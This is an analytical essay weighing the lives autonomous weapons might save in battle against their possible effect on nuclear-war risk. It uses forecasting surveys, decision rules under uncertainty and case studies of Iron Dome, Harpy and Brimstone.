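A 25% cut in the other 153,000 deaths would save 38,250 lives a year, or about 1.15 million over thirty years, three-quarters more than Bogosian's total. But the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of those deaths. If that war ended and no other replaced it, 58,300 deaths a year would remain, and the thirty-year saving would fall to about 437,000, a third less than Bogosian's total. One year's deaths are a poor guide to the next thirty years. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), deaths from all organised violence rose from 188,000 in 2024 to 245,000 in 2025.

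The best newer source on nuclear risk is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert put the probability at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Opinions varied widely within each group, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

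It's tempting to put the 5% into Aguirre's formula with four billion deaths, but the survey covers every catastrophe above ten million, and most of those might be far smaller. The result therefore depends on the average death toll, which the 5% leaves open. The table compares the risk up to 2045 with twenty years of savings at the 2025 rate, or 765,000 lives:

| Average deaths in a catastrophe | Break-even rise, experts (5%) | Break-even rise, superforecasters (1%) |
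|---|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 153% | 765% |
| 100 million | 15% | 77% |
| 1 billion | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 4 billion | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The top row is unrealistic because ten million deaths is the minimum, not the average. The other three rows are all defensible, but their break-even rises differ widely. A supporter who pairs the superforecasters' probability with 100 million deaths can accept a rise in nuclear risk of up to 77%, while an opponent who pairs the experts' probability with four billion deaths can accept only 0.4%.

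Williams and colleagues also report an earlier forecasting tournament that comes closer to Aguirre's kind of war. Forecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10%, or roughly 800 million people, by 2050. The median was 3.4% among 12 experts and about 1.8% among 88 superforecasters. Williams and colleagues convert these to 0.12% and 0.063% a year. With 800 million deaths, the expected toll is 960,000 a year on the experts' estimate and 504,000 on the superforecasters'. Saving 38,250 lives a year would therefore be cancelled out if the weapons raised the annual risk by about 4% or 8%, respectively. Both percentages are upper limits, since 800 million is again the minimum death toll. If Aguirre's 10% is right, the weapons would cause more deaths than they prevent on either estimate, though by much less than the 40 million in the original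 exchange.

Some estimates are much higher. In an interview summarised in Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*, Gross called the figure crude and linked it to a horizon of about 35 years. At 2% a year, the chance that a war has happened passes one-half after about that long. If such a war killed a billion people, the break-even rise would be only 0.19%.

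None of these forecasts has much of a track record. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, most of the evidence that good forecasters beat chance concerns events one to six months away. In a 2005 survey, the median security expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack happened, but if the estimate was correct, there was an 80% chance of that outcome, so it provides little evidence about whether the experts were right.

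### How many extra wars use up the saving

Bogosian's estimate of lives saved also assumes the number of wars stays the same. With 10% more wars it falls from 652,500 to about 457,000, and with a third more wars it falls to zero, even if nuclear risk doesn't change.

Bogosian studied this problem in an undergraduate paper and reported the result in 2017. If a government minded losing machines as much as losing soldiers, replacing soldiers with machines wouldn't reduce what it stood to lose in a war, so it would fight as often as before. Robots would increase total casualties only if governments saw the difference between losing an army of soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than one-third of everything they stood to lose in a war. Bogosian thought robots could either increase or reduce casualties, and expected them to do more good in wars of national security than in foreign interventions.

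The one-third threshold assumes that civilians make up half of the dead, a share Bogosian took from Eckhardt's 1989 work. It also depends on how governments respond to cheaper wars. If machines replaced every soldier and civilian deaths per war stayed the same, the number of wars would have to double to offset the soldiers' lives saved. A one-third threshold therefore implies that governments fight about twice as often when war becomes a third cheaper, which is a strong response. If the number of wars were inversely proportional to their cost, a one-third reduction in cost would produce only 50% more wars, and the cost would have to halve before total deaths rose.

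In *On AI Weapons*, Bogosian asked how many more wars it would take to outweigh the military benefits, leaving out the government's costs. With full automation, the number of wars must more than double if half of the dead are civilians, but must rise by only a third if three-quarters are. This third isn't interchangeable with the one in the 2017 post, which is a share of a government's costs.

The essay also collects civilian shares for recent wars, and they vary enormously. The last column gives the rise in the number of similar wars that would cancel the benefit of removing every soldier:

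| War | Civilian share of deaths | Break-even rise in the number of wars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falklands, 1982 | 0.3% | about 30,000% |
| Donbas, before 2022 | 25% | 300% |
| Bosnia | 40% | 150% |
| Lebanon, 1982 | 50–80% | 25–100% |
| Kosovo | 73–84% | 19–37% |

A reader suggested weighting the wars by number of victims. Bogosian objected that the Iran–Iraq War would then dominate the average, and estimates of its death toll differ widely.

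The civilian share also depends on which deaths count. In the 1991 Gulf War, civilians were between 8% and 17% of those killed directly, so the number of such wars would have to grow at least sixfold. But *On AI Weapons* notes that damage to public health in Iraq may bring the civilian toll to several hundred thousand. With 300,000 civilian deaths and about 115,000 military ones, the civilian share is 72%, and a rise of less than 40% in the number of wars is enough. The essay also points out that economic sanctions can harm civilians in the same way. Anyone who counts indirect deaths from war therefore has to count those from its alternatives too.

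### Mass killing with cheap drones

The formula leaves out another of Aguirre's arguments, that tiny drones built to find and kill people would be cheap enough to count as weapons of mass destruction. They might cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million.

Bogosian doubted that an attack on this scale was practical. Drones at that price could fly only about 100 metres, and longer-range ones cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm would need half an hour to spread over a radius of ten kilometres. During that time, most people would be indoors and the rest would hear the alarm. Aguirre replied that this argument assumed little progress in methods of attack and a willingness to protect every exposed place.

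Recent events somewhat support Aguirre's view on cost. According to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, Ukraine's drones can evidently kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. But human pilots choose most of those targets, and attacking a front line full of soldiers is a different problem from attacking a city.

Leaving nuclear risk aside, attacks that each killed 100,000 people would have to happen about once every five years to cancel Bogosian's saving of 21,750 lives a year. That seems very unlikely, so this argument adds to the case against the weapons but doesn't decide it. Founders Pledge also cites a forecast of a 75% chance that such drones will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. An attack of that size would be horrifying but would barely change this sum.

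### The input that decides the result

Changing one number at a time from the middle case shows which number matters most. The middle case assumes a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills four billion people. It also assumes that autonomous weapons raise that chance by a hundredth, to 10.1%, though this increase is an invented figure. The weapons save 0.65 million lives in conventional wars but add four million expected deaths from nuclear war, for a net loss of about 3.3 million lives over thirty years.

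| Input | Less favourable value | Net lives saved | More favourable value | Net lives saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conflict deaths a year | 58,300 | −3.6 million | 153,000 | −2.9 million |
| Cut in those deaths | 10% | −3.7 million | 50% | −2.7 million |
| Deaths in a nuclear war | 7 billion | −6.3 million | 1 billion | −0.3 million |
| Chance of a nuclear war | 20% | −7.3 million | 0.5% | +0.5 million |
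| Change in that chance | +10% | −39.3 million | −1% | +4.7 million |

Most of the public argument about autonomous weapons concerns the second row, but doubling the cut in deaths per war doesn't come close to changing the result. The last row matters far more than the others, and it's the only one where the direction of the effect is in doubt, because leaders may retaliate less for a lost machine than for a lost crew. If autonomous weapons made nuclear war just 1% less likely, that would save four million lives in expectation, about six times Bogosian's total battlefield saving.

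Neither side had an estimate of this number. Aguirre supposed a 10% rise to show how much harm it would do, and Bogosian called 10% too pessimistic without offering another figure. Williams and colleagues tested 23 policies for reducing nuclear risk, but none limited autonomous weapons.

Under the closest policy, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would suspend high-risk uses of AI in the systems that control their nuclear weapons. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. AI in nuclear command is presumably more dangerous than a swarm over a battlefield. If autonomous weapons raised nuclear risk by a tenth as much as the policy would cut it, the rise would be 2% on the experts' figures, which is enough to outweigh the military benefits if a catastrophe would kill a billion people. On the superforecasters'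 figures, the rise would be 0.7%, which isn't enough even if a catastrophe would kill four billion.

Another approach is to estimate how the weapons would change the chance of a particular war. The median expert put the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and would multiply their forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if they knew it was going to happen. For the overall forecast to stay the same, the risk without an invasion must be about 0.57 times the current figure:

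(0.25 × 2.3) + (0.75 × 0.57) ≈ 1

The gap between the two is about 1.73, so each percentage point that autonomous weapons added to the chance of an invasion would raise nuclear risk by about 1.7%. If the weapons made Taiwan harder to invade, each point they took off the chance of an invasion would lower nuclear risk by the same amount.

This is only a rough guide. The medians come from separate questions and may not be consistent with each other, and only 36 experts answered the question about how an invasion would change the risk. Their answers reflect how much news of an invasion would change their forecasts, which may differ from how much danger the invasion itself would cause, because an invasion would also be a sign of worsening relations, which are dangerous anyway. Still, the method replaces a number that is hard to picture with one that military analysts already debate.

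Asking the forecasters directly would also be cheap. Williams and colleagues paid their experts and superforecasters an average of $525 each, before prizes, so questioning all 151 again would cost about $80,000. The answers would still be opinions, but the sum currently depends on a number for which Aguirre and Bogosian had no such opinions to draw on.

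## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

A new survey would show what forecasters think autonomous weapons do to nuclear risk, but a government might doubt that their opinions were sound enough to stake millions of lives on. It would then have to choose without probabilities it could defend. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for doing so, and different rules can lead to different choices given the same facts.

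### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Economists have distinguished risk from uncertainty since Frank Knight wrote about the distinction in 1921. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but lack the information to assign them objective probabilities. Peterson (2006) describes a third situation, ignorance, in which people can't even list all the outcomes.

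Appraising autonomous weapons involves all three. After 300 realistic trials, an army can state a weapon's error rate with some confidence, so the error rate is close to a case of risk. Whether rival swarms make nuclear war more likely is a matter of uncertainty, because there are no past cases to calculate a frequency from. Two machines that have never met might do something nobody has thought of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that people facing such decisions usually have a vague sense of what is likely but can't give precise figures.

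### One table, three rules

The table below compares permitting autonomous weapons with prohibiting them over thirty years. It uses Bogosian's estimate of lives saved in battle and the expected death toll if the weapons raise the risk of nuclear war from 10% to 11%.

| | No escalation effect | Escalation effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permit | 0.65 million saved | 40 million lost |
| Prohibit | 0 | 0 |

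Comparing permission and prohibition by expected value requires a probability, *p*, that the escalation effect is real. The two options have the same expected value when 0.65 × (1 − *p*) = 40 × *p*, which gives a *p* of about 1.6%. Prohibition is better if *p* is higher than that.

Maximin, a rule for choosing without probabilities, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of permission is 40 million deaths and the worst outcome of prohibition is 0, so maximin selects prohibition however unlikely the escalation is. If the chance of escalation were one in a billion, the expected loss would be a small fraction of one life, but following maximin would still mean giving up 650,000 lives to avoid that risk.

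Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in hindsight and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret is 40 million deaths if states permit the weapons and the escalation effect is real, compared with 0.65 million if they prohibit the weapons and there is no such effect. The rule therefore again selects prohibition, whatever the probability that the effect is real.

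Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. The encyclopedia describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and a chemical treatment might save it. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the harm the chemical does to animals that drink there counts as −5. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will work, whether the lake will recover anyway, or whether it will die regardless. Maximin implies leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Minimax regret implies treating the lake, because failing to save it would be 7 points worse than treating it, while a useless treatment would be only 5 points worse than doing nothing. Hansson prefers maximin because he holds that precaution means avoiding the worst case. Other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to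 forgone benefits.

### A third case

So far the table has no case in which the weapons make nuclear war less likely, for instance by strengthening deterrence. Suppose that effect would be as large as the feared escalation:

| | Escalation | No large effect | Stronger deterrence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit | 40 million lost | 0.65 million saved | 40 million saved |
| Prohibit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin still favours prohibition, since the worst outcome of permission hasn't changed. Minimax regret now gives a tie, because either option could lead to 40 million more deaths than the other. Expected value depends on which large effect is more likely. If each has a 10% chance, they cancel out, and permission saves 520,000 lives on average. If the chance of escalation is 12% instead, permission leads to about 290,000 more deaths on average.

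The table assumes that a world without the weapons is equally dangerous in all three cases. A supporter might instead believe that, in the third case, deterrence is failing and only the weapons can restore it. Prohibition would then result in 40 million deaths and permission in none. The gap between the two options is the same as before, so expected value and minimax regret give the same answers as before. But both options now have a worst case of 40 million deaths, so maximin no longer favors either one.

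A deeper problem with maximin is that its precautionary case for a ban depends on which catastrophes the table lists and how it describes them. The 40 million is an average, calculated by multiplying four billion deaths by an added chance of one in 100. If the table listed the nuclear war instead, the worst outcome would be four billion deaths under either option, because such a war could happen with or without autonomous weapons. Maximin would then slightly favour permission, because it might save some soldiers before such a war. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it can't take account of permission making the war more likely.

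### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) defends maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls: people lack probabilities or have good reason to doubt them, they care little about the potential gains, and they face unacceptable outcomes. In a 2006 version, he adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt change. Gardiner cites estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that a loss of that size would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. Plausibly, people should care little about a two-year delay.

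Autonomous weapons meet some of the conditions. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how they affect the probability of nuclear war, and such a war would be unacceptable. Altmann and Sauer's account of two swarms starting a fight by mistake is also realistic enough to take seriously.

But it's hard to say that people should care little about the gains. Saving 650,000 lives matters more than avoiding a two-year delay in income, and a country facing invasion may care about little else. One could defend the condition by saying that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, but that defence works better when the gain is money. Here lives are at stake on both sides, so only someone who thinks a nuclear war might destroy civilisation has a strong case for treating the loss as different in kind.

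Maximin also requires a minimum that people can accept. Prohibition doesn't guarantee one, because Bogosian's middle case still includes a 10% chance of nuclear war without the weapons.

A less extreme rule would give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. If each death in the escalation case counted three times, the break-even probability in the two-case table would fall from 1.6% to about 0.5%. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) develops rules of this kind, and argues that an aversion to risk supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. *There is no core to precaution* denies that any single decision rule captures what careful people do.

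### Sunstein's objection

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that the principle in this form "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so it forbids every option.

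The objection applies to autonomous weapons, because a strict rule against every option with any chance of catastrophe would rule out both permitting and prohibiting them. Permitting them might lead to a war between machines, while a ban might leave an outnumbered country unable to defend itself or tempt a government to build the weapons in secret.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that spending heavily to prevent a complete disaster can make sense even when the disaster is unlikely, as with terrorism. He objects to counting the dangers of one option while overlooking those of the other.

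Defenders of precaution can reply with the philosopher Daniel Steel's requirement that a precautionary principle not also recommend against the precaution it supports. A rule against anything that *might* raise nuclear risk fails this test because it counts against both the weapons and the ban. A rule that required better evidence of danger could pass if such evidence existed for only one of the two dangers. There is currently little evidence for either, since RAND's wargame was only exploratory and Lin-Greenberg studied drones that people fly. A higher standard of evidence would probably exclude both dangers, and the decision would then rest on the smaller, better-supported effects.

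### Clueless about the long run

The table covers only thirty years, but the consequences continue after that. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the philosopher James Lenman's argument against consequentialism, which rests on such long-term consequences. Many important actions affect which people are born. Those people's actions affect who is born after them, and so on, so anyone can foresee only a tiny fraction of an action's consequences. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell which action is right. They couldn't even tell whether Hitler was wrong to begin the Holocaust. Since they plainly can, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

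In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves agrees with part of this. Helping an old woman across the road delays other pedestrians by a few seconds, and so may change which children their families conceive. These distant effects probably don't cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be good or bad, the typical net result is about 80 times the size of a single effect, and it grows with the number of effects.

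But Greaves denies that this should change what people do. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does, so these possibilities make no difference to the expected value of either choice. This reasoning relies on the principle that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence for each is the same, which leads to contradictions if people apply it carelessly. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour might give red a 50% chance, because the book is either red or not, or a much smaller chance, because there are many colours. Greaves thinks the principle is still sound in cases as symmetrical as the dictator's.

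The same reply applies to much of the distant future of autonomous weapons. If machines fight a war instead of soldiers, different people survive, and one of their descendants might start a worse war. Someone born because of a ban might also do so, so an appraisal can ignore both possibilities.

Greaves takes another kind of ignorance more seriously and calls it complex cluelessness. It arises when there are reasons to expect one option to have much better long-run effects, reasons to expect the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the decision whether to go to war as an example. Escalation and deterrence fit this description too. The argument that autonomous weapons would cause escalation concerns false alarms and machine speed, while the argument that they would deter attacks concerns what a rival expects to lose by attacking. These arguments aren't symmetric,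 so ignorance doesn't justify giving escalation and deterrence equal probabilities.

That rules out simply assigning the cases equal probabilities. Equal probabilities would make the two large effects in the three-case table cancel, leaving the battlefield saving to decide in favor of permission only because nobody knew anything about the larger effects.

One alternative is to use every probability that the evidence allows. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a large effect, and the evidence supports any split from 5% escalation and 15% deterrence to the reverse. In expectation, allowing the weapons saves about 4.5 million lives if deterrence is the likelier effect by that margin, and loses about 3.5 million if escalation is. Greaves considers three rules for choosing here. The first permits an option unless another does better at every supported probability, so it permits both. The second is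 stricter and permits an option only if no other does better at any of them, so it permits neither. Under the third, which Greaves finds most promising, it is indeterminate which option is permissible.

None of these rules determines what a government should do. But Greaves also observes that people choose jobs and degree courses under much the same uncertainty without being paralysed, so complex cluelessness may be less alarming than it first seems. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues from statistical theory that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if the effects of single acts are unpredictable. This argument suits a choice between rules for all states, but finding a pattern requires comparable cases, and there has been no earlier race to build weapons that choose their own targets.

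### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

In the high-end version of Aguirre's calculation, raising the chance of nuclear war by about one in 10,000 would cancel out all the lives saved on the battlefield. Some people think expected value gives the wrong answer when so small a change can outweigh 650,000 lives. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let ever smaller probabilities decide a choice as long as the stakes grow fast enough.

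The worry is most serious when the stakes include future generations. Suppose an opponent counts ten trillion people who would never live if a nuclear war ended humanity. An added chance of extinction of one in 15 million would then cancel the saving. No evidence could distinguish that chance from zero. A supporter could make the equally speculative claim that the weapons prevent extinction, and the decision would then depend on which side imagined the larger number.

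One remedy is to leave out catastrophes that aren't plausible. Hopster says that doom scenarios should pass a minimal test of plausibility before they justify precautions, which he notes the philosopher Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". David Resnik accepts that a threat can be plausible, because scientific arguments support it, and still be almost impossible. For autonomous weapons, a reasonable test is whether someone can explain each step from the weapon to the catastrophe. The accidental battle between swarms passes this test, since comparable things have happened between trading programs.

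A numerical cut-off is harder to defend because small risks add up. If governments ignored any added chance of nuclear war below one in 1,000, they could approve 1,000 separate policies that each came just under the limit. The combined chance of war would be about 63%.

The dispute matters less to the two-case table than it might seem, because the table's figure of 40 million deaths assumes an added chance of one in 100, which few people would call negligible. But nobody knows whether the true chance is one in 100 or one in 100,000, or whether the weapons reduce the risk. A government therefore can't tell whether the probability is tiny, so a rule against letting tiny probabilities decide doesn't help it.

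### Waiting before an irreversible step

Another argument for caution doesn't require any special fear of the worst case. It comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model using a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, while preserving the land keeps both choices open. If the owner will learn more before the second decision, keeping both choices open has a value of its own:

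Option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

Here *D* and *P* are the later benefits of developing and preserving, and E means the expected value. In the first term, the owner learns the benefits and then picks the larger, while in the second the owner has to pick using averages. Choosing with more information can't do worse on average, so the option value is never negative.

Suppose states think there is a 1% chance that autonomous weapons have the escalation effect. That is below the 1.6% break-even point, so expected value favours permission over a permanent ban. They could also wait ten years. If benefits and harms build up evenly over thirty years, the results are:

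| Policy | Expected lives saved |
|---|---:|
| Permit now, with no way back | 240,000 |
| Wait ten years, learn the truth, then decide | 430,000 |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then permit | 160,000 |
| Permit now, learn the truth, then withdraw if necessary | 510,000 |

Waiting is better than irreversible permission, even though it gives up ten years of benefits. The option value is the difference between the second and third rows, about 270,000 lives. Fisher stresses that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting, so the option value disappears if states learn nothing. The last row has the best result, so the argument for waiting also depends on states being unable to withdraw the weapons later.

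It would be hard to learn whether autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely. If the chance of nuclear war over thirty years is 10%, the chance of ten years without one is about 96.5%. If autonomous weapons raised the thirty-year risk to 11%, it would still be about 96.2%, so ten years without nuclear war would be almost no evidence either way. States would have to learn from wargames, tests and small incidents between machines, and some of those incidents happen only if somebody deploys the weapons. Waiting makes most sense if governments use the time for research that doesn't require deployment.

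Whether deployment is harder to reverse than prohibition depends partly on how irreversibility is defined. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that the term is poorly defined, since time runs one way and every loss is in a sense permanent. A soldier's death because an army lacked an autonomous weapon is as irreversible as a civilian's death caused by one. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on whether the effects would fade if people stopped supporting them and whether people could actively undo them.

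By that standard, the weapons are fairly reversible. States have destroyed tens of millions of landmines, and a drone that nobody maintains soon becomes useless. Their spread is much less reversible, because a government can't recall software that a militia has copied. Rivals may also have reorganised their armies around the weapons and be unwilling to go back.

On paper, a ban is easier to lift, but it has lasting drawbacks too. The OECD points out that policies can involve irreversible costs, such as equipment with only one use. Under a ban, firms would scrap specialised factories and engineers would move to other work, so a country that later lifted the ban might need years to catch up, which would be too late if it was invaded in the meantime.

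On balance, widespread deployment looks harder to reverse than prohibition, mainly because others can copy the weapons and there is a small chance of nuclear war. This is a reason to delay deployment, but a weaker reason to prohibit it permanently, because waiting is valuable only if the decision can still be made later. For a country already under attack, prohibition may be harder to reverse than deployment.

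### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this thin, the side without the burden of proof tends to win. The argument in Ethik und Militär puts that burden on people who want to restrict the weapons. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, instead puts it on the proponents of activities that threaten health or the environment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such rules require proponents to show that an activity is safe to some threshold, though they are commonly misread as requiring certainty.

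The level of that threshold can matter more than who has to meet it. If opponents had to show that escalation was more likely than not, states in the two-case table would permit weapons with a 40% chance of the escalation effect, at an expected loss of 15.6 million lives. Wrongly permitting weapons in that table does about 62 times as much harm as wrongly prohibiting them, so opponents should have to show only that the chance of escalation is above 1.6%. But once the table includes stronger deterrence, wrongly prohibiting weapons could do just as much harm, and the argument for such a low standard of proof no longer holds.

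Dividing the burden of proof makes more sense than putting it all on one side. Armies and manufacturers have the weapons and the test results, so they should have to show how often the machines hit the wrong people and whether operators can stop them. That gives them a reason to run the tests. A rule that treats weapons as safe until someone proves otherwise rewards them for not testing. Opponents can't test a secret swarm, but they can be asked for a plausible account of how it might start a war and any evidence that supports it. Neither side can prove how the weapons will affect the risk of nuclear war, so requiring such proof would decide the question against whichever side had to provide it.

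Both sides can cite past forecasts about weapons. Opponents can answer promises of cleaner war with the example of Richard Gatling, who wrote in 1877 that he had hoped his rapid-firing gun would reduce the need for large armies, and so save men from battle and disease. The armies of 1914 were still enormous. Against predictions of uncontrolled spread, supporters can cite President Kennedy's fear in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Fewer than ten had them by 1980.

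The two failures aren't quite alike, because a warning can help prevent what it predicts. Kennedy's warning came five years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his forecast may have been reasonable for a world without the treaty. Ignoring warnings has also turned out badly. Regulators allowed asbestos use to continue for years because nobody had finished proving that it caused lung disease.

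A poor forecasting record is a reason to consider a wider range of probabilities in both directions, not to move the estimate towards the answer one already prefers. In the two-case table, a 1% chance of escalation favours permission and a 3% chance favours a ban. No forecaster's record is good enough to distinguish between those probabilities, so the wider range leaves the verdict open.

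## Applying the method to three kinds of weapon

A single rule on autonomous weapons would cover an interceptor that destroys a rocket over a city, a drone that dives on radars and a swarm that hunts pedestrians. The calculations so far have treated these as one group, with one figure for lives saved in battle and another for the added risk of nuclear war. Applying the same steps to each kind separately leads to different conclusions, and only the conclusion about radar-hunting drones depends heavily on a nuclear risk that nobody can estimate.

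### Defences against incoming missiles

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, protects towns from short-range rockets. A radar tracks each rocket after launch, and a computer calculates where it will land. The system fires interceptors only at rockets heading for populated areas. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, militants in Gaza fired about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells in the summer of 2014. Around 800 threatened populated areas, and Iron Dome destroyed 735 of them. An interceptor costs $40,000 to $50,000, so not firing at the other 3,700 saved at least $148 million.

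It's harder to estimate how many lives Iron Dome saved. In the 2006 Lebanon war, before Israel had the system, 901 of Hezbollah's rockets landed in populated areas and 44 Israelis died, about one death for every 20 rockets. At that rate, Iron Dome saved about 36 lives in 2014 and about 70 in 2021, when by one count it destroyed 1,428 rockets. In CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel*, Moshe Patel, an Israeli missile-defence official, said it had saved thousands of lives over recent conflicts. At the 2006 rate, saving that many would take tens of thousands of interceptions, but the manufacturer claims only thousands, according to Reuters' *Israel's Iron Dome*. Later rockets may have been deadlier, but Patel's figure still looks too high.

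The interceptors cost about $1 million per life saved if each rocket takes only one. Development and batteries add much more. The United States contributed almost $1.3 billion from 2011 to 2015, and by April 2016 Iron Dome had made about 1,500 interceptions, enough to save 73 lives at the 2006 rate. The American contribution alone comes to nearly $18 million per life, though the batteries are still in use and the interceptions also prevented injuries and damage.

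A human veto is worth little here because the rockets arrive so quickly. In HowStuffWorks' *How Israel's Iron Dome Defense System Works*, missile-defence expert Ian Williams says an operator has "seconds to minutes" to take control and respond. CEPA's *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards* reports that attackers have also learned to fire many rockets at once, as many as 130 in one attack in 2021. If a fifth of those were heading for populated areas, an operator with 30 seconds would have just over a second to judge each one.

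*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that such defences can also run in a mode where a person approves each launch, and that the choice of mode depends on the threat. Only the interceptions a person would have approved too late count as a benefit of autonomy. If operators could have approved 80% of the 2021 interceptions in time, autonomy saved 14 of the 70 lives.

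The benefit remains when a rival copies the weapon, because two neighbours can both protect their towns. The main cost of the race is that attackers buy more rockets and defenders buy more interceptors.

The worst likely accident is shooting down an airliner. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) distinguish defences against rockets from defences against aircraft, which can kill the people on board. If a mistaken shot killed 200 people, it would cancel out the lives saved by about 4,100 interceptions. In a war like the one in 2021, the shield would still be the better choice by expected value unless the chance of such an accident were above 35%. But it would be the worse choice under maximin and minimax regret, because the accident would kill more people than the rockets would.

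That's a good reason to stop these machines from firing at aircraft on their own, though not to leave a city undefended. SIPRI notes that crews generally load the flight paths of civilian aircraft into such systems. Human approval isn't a complete safeguard either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was a fighter diving to attack, even though the ship's computer had correctly showed that the plane was climbing and using a civilian frequency.

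Defence against nuclear missiles needs to be judged separately. Suppose two rivals have 200 nuclear missiles each, and a surprise attack by A would destroy 180 of B's. If A also has a shield that stops 90% of incoming missiles, only two of B's remaining 20 get through. If B fires all 200 first, 20 get through. The shield therefore protects A best when A strikes first, which weakens crisis stability. B would need 380 missiles to land 20 after a surprise attack, even if A could still destroy no more than 180. But a shield whose operators approved every interceptor launch would have the same effect, so this is an objection to strong missile defence rather than to autonomy.

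### Weapons that hunt radars and vehicles

Israel's Harpy seeks out radars, and Britain's Brimstone missile seeks out armoured vehicles when in its autonomous mode. Both choose their own targets inside an area that a person has set. SIPRI says the operator has to judge before launch whether civilians or friendly troops are in the area. Much of the human control therefore consists of that one judgement.

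The judgement can soon be out of date. Rising Kashmir's *Harpy drones used by Indian military to target enemy air defence systems* gives Harpy's endurance as up to nine hours. If there were a 5% chance each hour that civilians would enter the search area, the chance would be 37% over nine hours, but less than 0.1% in the minute or so that Brimstone needs to fly 20 kilometres. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore have special concerns about Harpy. They would also require that an operator be able to call off a Brimstone after launch, but SIPRI found that nobody can do this in its autonomous mode unless the crew chooses to guide it with a laser.

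The British stopped relying on the autonomous mode when they fought among civilians. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents to the missile's radar. The rules in Afghanistan also required a person to watch each attack until impact, so the RAF had a laser seeker added to let crews pick the target. SIPRI, however, cites reports that the missile can reject buses and cars. Both accounts may be true, because the radar could distinguish a bus from a tank but not from the pickup trucks that insurgents use.

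The RAF first fired a radar-guided salvo in combat in September 2011, against a large group of armoured vehicles in Libya. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) reports that crews fired about two dozen missiles, saw seven or eight vehicles burning, and probably hit more. CSIS found no report of civilian harm. Two months earlier, the RAF had fired laser-guided Brimstones one at a time at tanks hidden in a narrow alley.

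Suppose a missile recognises every tank but mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a tank. In a desert with 20 tanks and two lorries, it would almost never pick a lorry. On the edge of a town with 20 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles, it would also pick two civilian vehicles, so one target in 11 would be civilian. A good safety record in the desert is therefore weak evidence of how the same missile would perform near a town.

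Newer versions of Harpy, including the Harop, let an army choose between autonomous and human-guided modes. SIPRI found that armies seem to reserve the autonomous mode for radars. For targets such as armoured vehicles, they seem to prefer a human operator, who can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. An operator can also use the weapon against people. Azerbaijan reportedly used the human-guided mode in 2016 when its Harops hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

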